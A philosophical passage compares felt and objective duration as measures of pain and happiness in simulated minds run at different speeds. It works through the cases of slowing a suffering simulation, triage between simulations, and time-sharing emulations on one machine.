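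In each row, one option is best on one view and no worse than the alternatives on the other, so an operator who can't decide between the views can still choose. If the engineer is an hour away, slowing the simulation to *r* = 0.1 cuts the felt pain from an hour to six minutes. Pausing it is better still if felt duration counts, and no worse if objective duration does. Pruss's count of transitions leads to the same choices as felt duration. On Lee's position, the options can't be ranked because there is no amount of pain to compare.

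The views conflict when the operator has to choose between different experiences. Six simulated minutes of pain at *r* = 0.1 take an hour, and twelve at *r* = 10 take 72 seconds. Someone who goes by felt duration should choose the six minutes, and someone who goes by the clock should choose the twelve. The views also conflict when two simulations are in pain until somebody helps them, and one runs ten times faster than the other. If felt duration is what counts, the fast one should get help first, because each minute of delay adds ten times as much pain for it, but if objective duration counts, they have equal claims.

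Felt and objective duration also give different results when a computer that can run one happy emulation at *r* = 1 has enough memory to run ten of them in turns at *r* = 0.1. An hour of computing produces one hour of happiness either way when measured by felt duration, but the ten emulations have ten hours between them when measured by objective duration, with the waits included. By the objective measure, the operator could get any amount of happiness from a single machine by adding emulations and slowing them all down, while computing almost nothing for each mind. A believer in objective duration can avoid this by counting only the time the computer spends on each emulation, which makes the total one hour, the same as by felt duration.
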